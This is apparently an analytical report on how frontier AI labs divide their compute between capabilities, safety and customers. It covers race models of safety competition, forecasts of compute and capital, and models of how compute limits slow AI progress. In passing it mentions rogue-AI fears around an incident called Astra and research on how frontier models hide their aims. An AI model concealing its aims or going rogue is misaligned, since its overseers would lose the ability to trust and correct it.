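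Astra also left OpenAI short of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could serve existing subscribers. OpenAI hasn't published how it divided its chips during the shortage, which would show whether the safety teams kept theirs.

### What departing staff say

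Some employees who resigned in 2026 thought their companies were doing far too little. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, but he considers current models low-risk.

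David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and those who stay have jobs and shares to protect. Leike's 2024 complaint was useful because it concerned something measurable, the chips his team received. Complaints about culture are harder to check from outside. Anthropic has also lost supporters outside the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

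### Verified disclosures of compute use

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a way to check how labs use their chips.

1. A lab logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person who ran it. Depending on the job, the log also records the model, the data, a transcript and whether the results feed into training.
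2. The lab converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't.
3. The lab publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This rule understates how much a lab does for safety, but it stops the lab from relabelling ordinary research as safety work. In the earlier example, the lab would have to report 5 per cent for other research instead of 20.

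The proposal includes an example disclosure and a second version in which the lab has moved most of its capabilities compute elsewhere. Both are illustrations, not measurements of any lab.

| Use of compute | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | About 1% |
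| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, other research is about 6 per cent of all research, the same as Anthropic's figure for July. Larsen and Dean may have based their example on that figure, so the match isn't independent evidence. The classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does. If that were realistic, a lab short of chips would be considerably tempted to switch its classifiers off, because it could then serve almost a fifth more customers.

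The second column also shows where the chips might go if labs had to limit capabilities research. That research loses 45 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that labs move resources to either safety research or wider use of existing AI if automated AI research crosses set risk thresholds. A lab with a queue of customers would presumably prefer wider use. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. But the limit would not guarantee much more safety research.

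Anthropic, which has started to measure its own allocation, calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The claim is convincing for total compute. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so an auditor could compare their logs with bills from cloud companies. Google owns its chips, so an auditor there would have to rely more on power use and site visits. The purpose of a job is much harder to verify, because an auditor has to read the research to know whether chip-hours labelled "alignment" are labelled fairly.

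Labs are reluctant to let outsiders publish findings from research of that kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. An auditor of compute might have less trouble, because a percentage reveals less than a research method does. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement about individual jobs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company will let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

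### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition gives labs a reason to neglect safety even when they have plenty of chips. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

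Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower stays behind, the follower's expected value is s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected value is about s − Δ. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to es ≤ Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

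s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

The paper reaches the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by taking the extra risk. A lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe. Either halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8.

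The safer outcome also requires the leader to believe that the follower will take some precautions. If the leader expects the follower to take none, it can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level below 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues use the safer outcome, so their formula rests on an optimistic assumption about how much labs trust one another.

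The paper also works out the average risk when capabilities are random. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from cutting a few precautions and would risk disaster in a race it might win anyway. But labs already know a good deal about their own position, so the last two rows are a better guide to the effect of publishing how they use their compute. In this example, sharing that information reduces the risk, but with greater enmity and a wider spread of capabilities, it can increase the risk. The model also gives teams no way to prove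 that they are being careful, which is the main purpose of a verified disclosure.

### When competition rewards safety

The race model assumes that safety only slows a lab down. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued more broadly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, liability law and regulation all give companies reasons to make safe products, though competition can still leave those reasons too weak.

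It is easy to add customers to the model. Suppose they reward safety enough that each unit of it costs a team only k points of its score instead of 1. The follower then has to give up more safety to make up the same lead, and the leader's choice becomes

s = Δ/(ke), again up to 1.

If k is 0.5, the leader in the earlier example chooses s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If customers value safety at more than it costs, a team raises its score by being safer, so competition pushes every team towards complete safety.

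*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) describes another way for careful teams to do well. In its model, teams copy the strategies that have worked best for others, and a careless team can cause a disaster that loses it everything it has won. In a short race where careless teams work 1.5 times as fast, careful teams do better and others copy them if carelessness leads to disaster more than about 78 per cent of the time. Below about 33 per cent, the extra speed is worth the risk for all the teams. Between those figures, carelessness spreads even though all the teams would be better off if they were all careful.

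In that model, a lab therefore loses by cutting corners on safety only when the risk of disaster is very high. A lab facing a 10 per cent risk would still gain from doing so. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the race.

### How well the models fit

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, such as agents that stay within their instructions, but they gain little from safeguards against other people's misuse. Treating safety as a single number hides this difference. Competition could lead the same lab to spend more on reliable agents and less on preventing misuse.

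Recruitment gives labs another reason to spend on safety, if Amodei is right that they copy the practices candidates praise. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

The model also treats capability as fixed, but a lab may need better models to do better safety research. Researchers can't test a frontier model's abilities, or study how it hides its aims, until someone has trained it. A lab that fell far behind might therefore learn less about the most serious dangers, however much it spent. This supports Amodei's case for staying at the frontier, but it also gives every lab an argument for going faster. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence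 as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company needs AI that improves AI, which fits the original model better. A lab that expects rivals to beat it without such AI has a great deal to lose by coming second, and in the model this works like high enmity. Companies do exaggerate dangers in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about. But Anthropic's use of its chips is consistent with the stated need, since in July AI-driven research used twice as much computing power as safety did.

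Many people inside the labs also describe the pressure the model predicts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

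OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless slowed down on their own. Deutscher reports that on the day Anthropic announced its training delay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that OpenAI says this hurt it competitively. The two labs were close rivals, so the race model can't explain their slowing down as the1 caution of labs with comfortable leads. The summer's incidents probably persuaded them that the danger was greater than they had thought. The model leaves out such discoveries, because its teams know the risks from the start. It also has only one race, whereas a real lab that loses its lead for six weeks can win it back with a later model.

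OpenAI still wants common limits, since a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The reader on LessWrong suggested adding a regulator to the race model, and a simple version shows why that might work. If every team must keep its safety at 0.5 or higher, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose 0.7, because the follower would have to break the rule to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and a minimum of 0.8 would let the leader be completely safe. But the leader has to be sure that the follower is obeying. If the follower could secretly drop to zero, the leader would again have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would break the rule.

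## Forecasts of labs' computing power and capital

How hard labs can race over the next few years depends on how much computing power and money they have. The simplest forecasts assume that past growth will continue. Some forecasters instead count the data centres that companies are building, or work out which physical limit labs will hit first. The most elaborate forecasts use economic models in which investors decide how much to spend.

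### Extending a trend

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. A lab can reuse its chips after a run, so they counted only the value the chips lost during it, plus electricity. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value a year, which gives

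hardware cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32.

For a hypothetical 90-day run on 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the formula gives a cost of about $24 million, although the chips would cost $300 million to buy. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a calculated cost of $40 million and a purchase price of $800 million.

The cost of these runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 3.8 years before the start of 2027. Multiplying its cost of $40 million by 2.4^3.8 gives about $1.1 billion, which Cottier and colleagues rounded to $1 billion. The ends of the interval give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion.

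No lab has published the cost of its largest training run of 2026, so nobody can check this forecast directly. The largest run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If H100s did that work at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed and rented for $2 an hour, it would have cost about $800 million. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those from their main method, so the comparable figure is roughly $400 million. Their trend gives $310 million for that date. The forecast was therefore about right up to mid-2025, and perhaps a little low.

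*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. It projected that a single system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Growth has been faster so far. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by July 2026. Doubling every nine months would have given about 710,000.

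Epoch AI has also extrapolated revenue trends. Since reaching $1 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. It called the method aggressive, because growth this fast usually slows, and noted that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's. The method worked in this case, but it can't be used to predict when such growth has to stop.

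### How long labs can outgrow the industry

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI worked out how long the leading labs could keep adding compute faster than the rest of the world. If a group of labs has a share s₀ of the world's compute today, its share after t years is

s(t) = s₀ × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^t.

In his example, Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)) and reaching 84 per cent after five years (0.2 × (4/3)⁵). It would reach 100 per cent after 5.6 years (ln 5 ÷ ln(4/3)), around the end of 2031.

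The date depends heavily on the growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a more recent figure for the growth of world compute, 2.6-fold in a year.

| Starting share | Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after five years | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (two labs) | 4× | 3× | 84% | End of 2031 |
| 20% (two labs) | 4× | 2.6× | Impossible | Early 2030 |
| 20% (two labs) | 3× | 2.6× | 41% | 2037 |
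| 45% (five labs) | 4× | 3× | Impossible | Early 2029 |

The 45 per cent in the last row is an assumption based on Epoch AI's judgement that the five largest labs together had less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

Growth in the labs' compute will have to slow well before they hold 100 per cent of the world's supply. Other companies hold much of the remaining capacity on long contracts, and Meta will not readily give up the chips it uses to select advertisements. A lab can buy out another user, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but this gets more expensive as the easier deals run out. Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

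To keep quadrupling their compute after that, labs would need the world's compute to quadruple each year. In 2025 the world's compute tripled while the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by 70 per cent, so compute multiplied by about 1.8 times as much as spending did. At that ratio, spending would have to multiply by about 2.3 each year for compute to quadruple. If the only other source of growth were chips becoming 30 per cent more cost-effective a year, spending would have to multiply by 3.1 each year.

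Josh You assumes AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7 per cent of the world's current output. He thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Progress would continue even if growth slowed. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents and added 50 million every year, its stock would still grow by 50 per cent in the first year, 33 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. Chips would also keep improving, so the same money would buy more computing power. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than before.

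### Counting planned data centres

Outsiders can anticipate many large data centres because they take so long to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes forecasts based on construction progress and the timelines in permit applications. Epoch AI also uses satellite images to estimate how much power a site will have, and from that its computing capacity.

For the largest sites, Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80 per cent of the time, and the opening date to be within three months. One early forecast, for Microsoft's Fairwater campus, was fairly accurate. Epoch AI expected the first phase to be running in March 2026, and its later data show 450,000 H100-equivalents at the Wisconsin site by mid-April.

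Tracking planned sites can reveal a pause that a trend line misses. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and extending that trend gives a site of about 3.9 million H100-equivalents by October 2027. But in June 2026 Epoch AI found no planned site that would be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. These figures may be too high, because delays are more likely than early openings.

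The count becomes less useful further ahead, because companies haven't yet chosen the sites they will open in 2030. Epoch AI's data also cover only about 26 per cent of the world's AI compute, although they probably include most of the largest sites. And a lab can connect several data centres for one training run, so runs could keep growing even if no record-breaking sites open for a while.

Capital spending is easy to forecast over a few months. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. A forecast for several years ahead has to consider whether the companies can fund the spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third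 quarter. Once it does, they have to draw on savings or raise money from investors and lenders.

### Why longer waits could slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that computing power would grow more slowly as projects got larger, even if investors remained willing to pay.

1. Nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors prefer to spend in stages and look at the results of each before paying for the next.
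2. They learn the results only after the lab has built the capacity, trained a model on it and sold the model to customers.
3. Larger projects need things that take longer to build, so investors wait longer for the results of each stage.
4. These delays add up, and compute falls further and further behind its old trend.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
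| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

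The five-year delay depends heavily on how often investors wait for results. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about six doublings. The extra lead times add up to about six years if investors wait after every doubling, but to under three if they wait only after each tenfold increase. A much smaller effect is also plausible, according to the essay, with lead times growing by only four months for each tenfold increase.

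Companies can shorten some of these waits. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have all the money. Epoch AI (2025) later found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, the short end of the range in the table. Investors may also not need to wait for sales if they can use better tests to predict a model's usefulness early.

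The slowdown had not appeared in labs' spending by late 2026. Epoch AI's November figures show compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic has also promised about $900 billion over two decades, some of it conditional, rather than waiting for the results of one stage before ordering the next.

Labs have avoided much of the wait by renting capacity that others had already built. That works only while other users have a large share of the world's chips to give up. If the leading labs' share keeps rising, they will depend more on new construction, and the lead-time argument will become stronger. The argument already fits the expected gap before a data centre much larger than Colossus 2 opens.

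### Finding the first physical limit

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, examined how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of several physical limits would allow, and treated the limit with the lowest estimate as the one labs would reach first.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
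| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Some training steps must happen one after another, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that electrical power was likely to be the first limit.

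The power calculation starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double their speed for the same power, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

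Epoch AI expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with AI using 30 and other computing the rest. If one company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 per cent of its share for a single training run, it would have 8 gigawatts, which would be enough for the run.

The estimate of 30 gigawatts now looks low. OpenAI alone plans to have that much by 2030, though it may fall short. The training forecast is still within reach. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2025, the largest run would have to grow about threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, which is slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth of recent years.

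Epoch AI's analysis leaves out investment decisions, so it does not forecast whether a lab will pay for such a run. Bengio and colleagues similarly judge that energy and chip production are unlikely to stop growth before 2030, but say it is unknown whether investment will continue at the necessary level. In one of their scenarios, investors see lower returns and AI progress slows.

### The AI 2027 forecast

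AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI advancing to superintelligence within a few years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, combined several methods to estimate the computing power behind the scenario. Chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories would make 1.65 times as many, though advanced packaging and memory would limit production. Together, these gave 2.25-fold annual growth in world compute. The leading lab's share of that compute would grow by half each year, so its own compute would grow about 3.4-fold.

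| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Leading lab's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI: $16.3 billion |
| Leading lab's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion expected |
| Leading lab's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | OpenAI: about $35 billion expected; Anthropic: $33 billion in nine months |
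| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Nearly $700 billion expected from the largest cloud companies |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | Largest known: 5 × 10²⁶ |

The spending figure comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It leaves out smaller builders but includes future leases, power contracts and maintenance, so the comparison is rough.

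Dean's forecast was very accurate about labs' total resources but less accurate about how labs would use them. The largest known training run is an eighth of the size he forecast, though a lab may have secretly done a larger one. He also estimated, in what he called a best guess, that OpenAI used 40 per cent of its compute for training runs in 2024 and 4 per cent for experiments, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that experiments used more compute than final training runs did.

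In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project scored its own scenario's predictions for 2025. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run a possible exception. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. For 2026, the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic passed that revenue by the end of July, but its listing valued it at only $1.5 trillion. Investors have therefore valued labs at a lower multiple of revenue than the scenario assumed.

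### Letting investment respond to returns

All these forecasts either assume a level of spending or estimate only what is physically possible. *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model, available on Epoch AI's website, that calculates investment instead of assuming it. In the model, investment buys effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts gains from better algorithms. This compute automates some of the tasks people do, which raises economic output and leaves more to consume or to invest in further compute.

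This feedback can justify enormous spending. Epoch AI's essay on lead times notes that the optimal choice in GATE is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result the essay calls dubious. This sum is about 25 times the total AI spending expected for 2026.

Uncertainty about the returns explains much of the difference. Suppose $1 trillion of data centres would return $5 trillion if AI could automate a large part of the economy, and $0.5 trillion if it couldn't. An investor who was sure of automation would build them at once. An investor who thought automation had a 10 per cent chance would expect only $0.95 trillion back and wouldn't build them. GATE also doesn't explicitly include many of the construction delays that slow real projects.

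The $25 trillion figure is therefore a poor forecast of what companies will spend. The model is more useful for comparing the effects of different assumptions, such as how much investment should rise if automation proves easier than expected. Extrapolating a trend can't show this because it doesn't model investors' decisions.

### Money for a newer lab

Financing matters even more in forecasts for newer labs, which may have large contracts but little money. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, agreed in March 2026 to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems starting early in 2027, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). But the median estimate from the forecasting company FutureSearch is that the lab will have about 0.7 gigawatts of dedicated capacity at the end of 2028.

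A gigawatt of data centre costs $50–60 billion to build, and the lab's known funding is a $2 billion seed round plus an undisclosed investment from Nvidia. Its attempt to raise much more at a valuation of about $50 billion had stalled by early 2026 as co-founders left. Renting would spread the cost, but at Amodei's figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the seed round would pay for about two months. FutureSearch found no public site or power contract for the Nvidia systems.

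FutureSearch sees a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.18 gigawatts, for instance if funding falls short, and a one-in-ten chance of more than 1.83, for instance if Nvidia backs a rapid build and other suppliers add capacity. Its median of 0.74 gigawatts looks somewhat high. FutureSearch expects a few hundred megawatts from the Nvidia deal by then, and 100–200 from Google and other cloud companies. The Nvidia deal would have to supply at least 540 megawatts to reach the median, which is more than half of the promised gigawatt in under two years.

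FutureSearch also lowered its forecasts for several other new labs because start-ups were finding it harder to raise money. Its median forecast for one of them, Ineffable Intelligence, is only 0.11 gigawatts.

### Political limits and lost funding

Governments could make any of these forecasts wrong by deciding who may have chips or train large models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting companies have large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept government oversight. Companies might eventually need approval before each frontier training run. Countries without certified regulation could not import the chips. Under such rules, a lab could have enough power, money and data for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations and still be unable to start it.

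Some forecasts capture a little of this. An outsider who follows permits will notice when a county rejects a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. But none of the main projections estimates the probability of a national ban, a new export rule or an agreement among labs to slow down.

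Politics can also change how a lab uses its compute without changing how much it has. If a law limited capabilities research to 15 per cent of a lab's chips, an accurate forecast of the lab's total compute could still lead people to badly overestimate the size of its next training run. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining had a similar effect on a small scale, since the company kept its chips.

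A sudden loss of funding would affect individual labs' compute more than the world's total. If a lab that had been quadrupling its compute each year could add none for a year, it would end the year with a quarter of what its trend predicted. The shortfall might take a year or two to appear, because capacity the lab had already ordered and could still pay for would keep arriving. Most of the chips it could no longer afford would still exist, and a competitor might rent them. Growth in world compute would slow sharply only if the cloud companies also cut their spending, which is more likely now that they need outside money to keep increasing it.

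Even a modest yearly risk adds up over several years. If a lab had a 15 per cent chance each year of losing its funding, it would have only a 52 per cent chance of keeping it for four years. A forecast for 2030 that assumed steady funding would then leave out a 48 per cent chance that the lab loses it.

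## Models of how compute limits change the pace of AI progress

If a lab can't get more chips, its progress would slow rather than stop, because it still has its existing models and methods, and its researchers can still find better methods. How much it slowed would depend on how far better methods can replace the missing chips, and on whether AI systems can do much of the research needed to find those methods.

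Most models of how compute limits change the pace of AI progress use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a lab doubles the compute in a training run and better methods get three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute rises sixfold. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has called such improvements in methods "compute multipliers".

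Time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

### When compute grows more slowly

METR found that the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Computing power also grew at a steady rate in those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use these two trends to work out what would happen if compute growth slowed, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

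1. Time horizon Y depends on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is the gain from better methods.
2. Experiments improve the methods. The rate of improvement is dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that good ideas get harder to find more quickly.
3. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of the methods is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the methods settle at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
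4. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, and research compute grows at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β)g.
5. Since time horizon and compute both grew steadily, a 1 per cent rise in effective compute must have lengthened the time horizon by about the same percentage, γ, throughout the period.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g.

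Time horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. Both rates are logarithmic, so doubling compute each year is half the growth rate of quadrupling it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, a lab that quadruples its compute each year doubles its time horizon about every seven months, which matches METR's trend. If the lab only doubles its compute each year, its time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

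The derivation holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single value of γ explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95 per cent once they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. The fit is good across four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

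The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those plans, the 50 per cent time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. OpenAI has since expanded its plans, but they still imply slower growth. Going from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030 would multiply power by about 1.7 a year, compared with about three a year in 2024 and 2025.

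The delays are longer if γ falls as compute rises, as the levelling-off suggests it might. A one-week time horizon at 50 per cent reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two. The length of the delay is therefore much less certain than whether there would be a delay.

### Adding AI researchers

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out progress that AI itself drives. In their main model, only compute limits how fast methods improve, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. They say their forecast would hold only until such a process began.

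METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best test of that assumption so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

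If compute were the only input, doubling the pace would require doubling the growth rate of research compute, for example from fourfold a year to sixteenfold. Anthropic's prospectus suggests its research compute spending grew five- or sixfold in the year to mid-2026, assuming the cost of serving customers is mostly compute. That growth could explain a doubling of the pace only if research compute had previously grown less than about 2.5-fold a year. METR's result is therefore hard to explain with the compute-only model.

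The result is uncertain, though. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's overall range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

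One alternative explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the change. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it could be a delayed benefit of training models to reason on a large scale. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view of the current pace, but outsiders can't see the evidence for that view.

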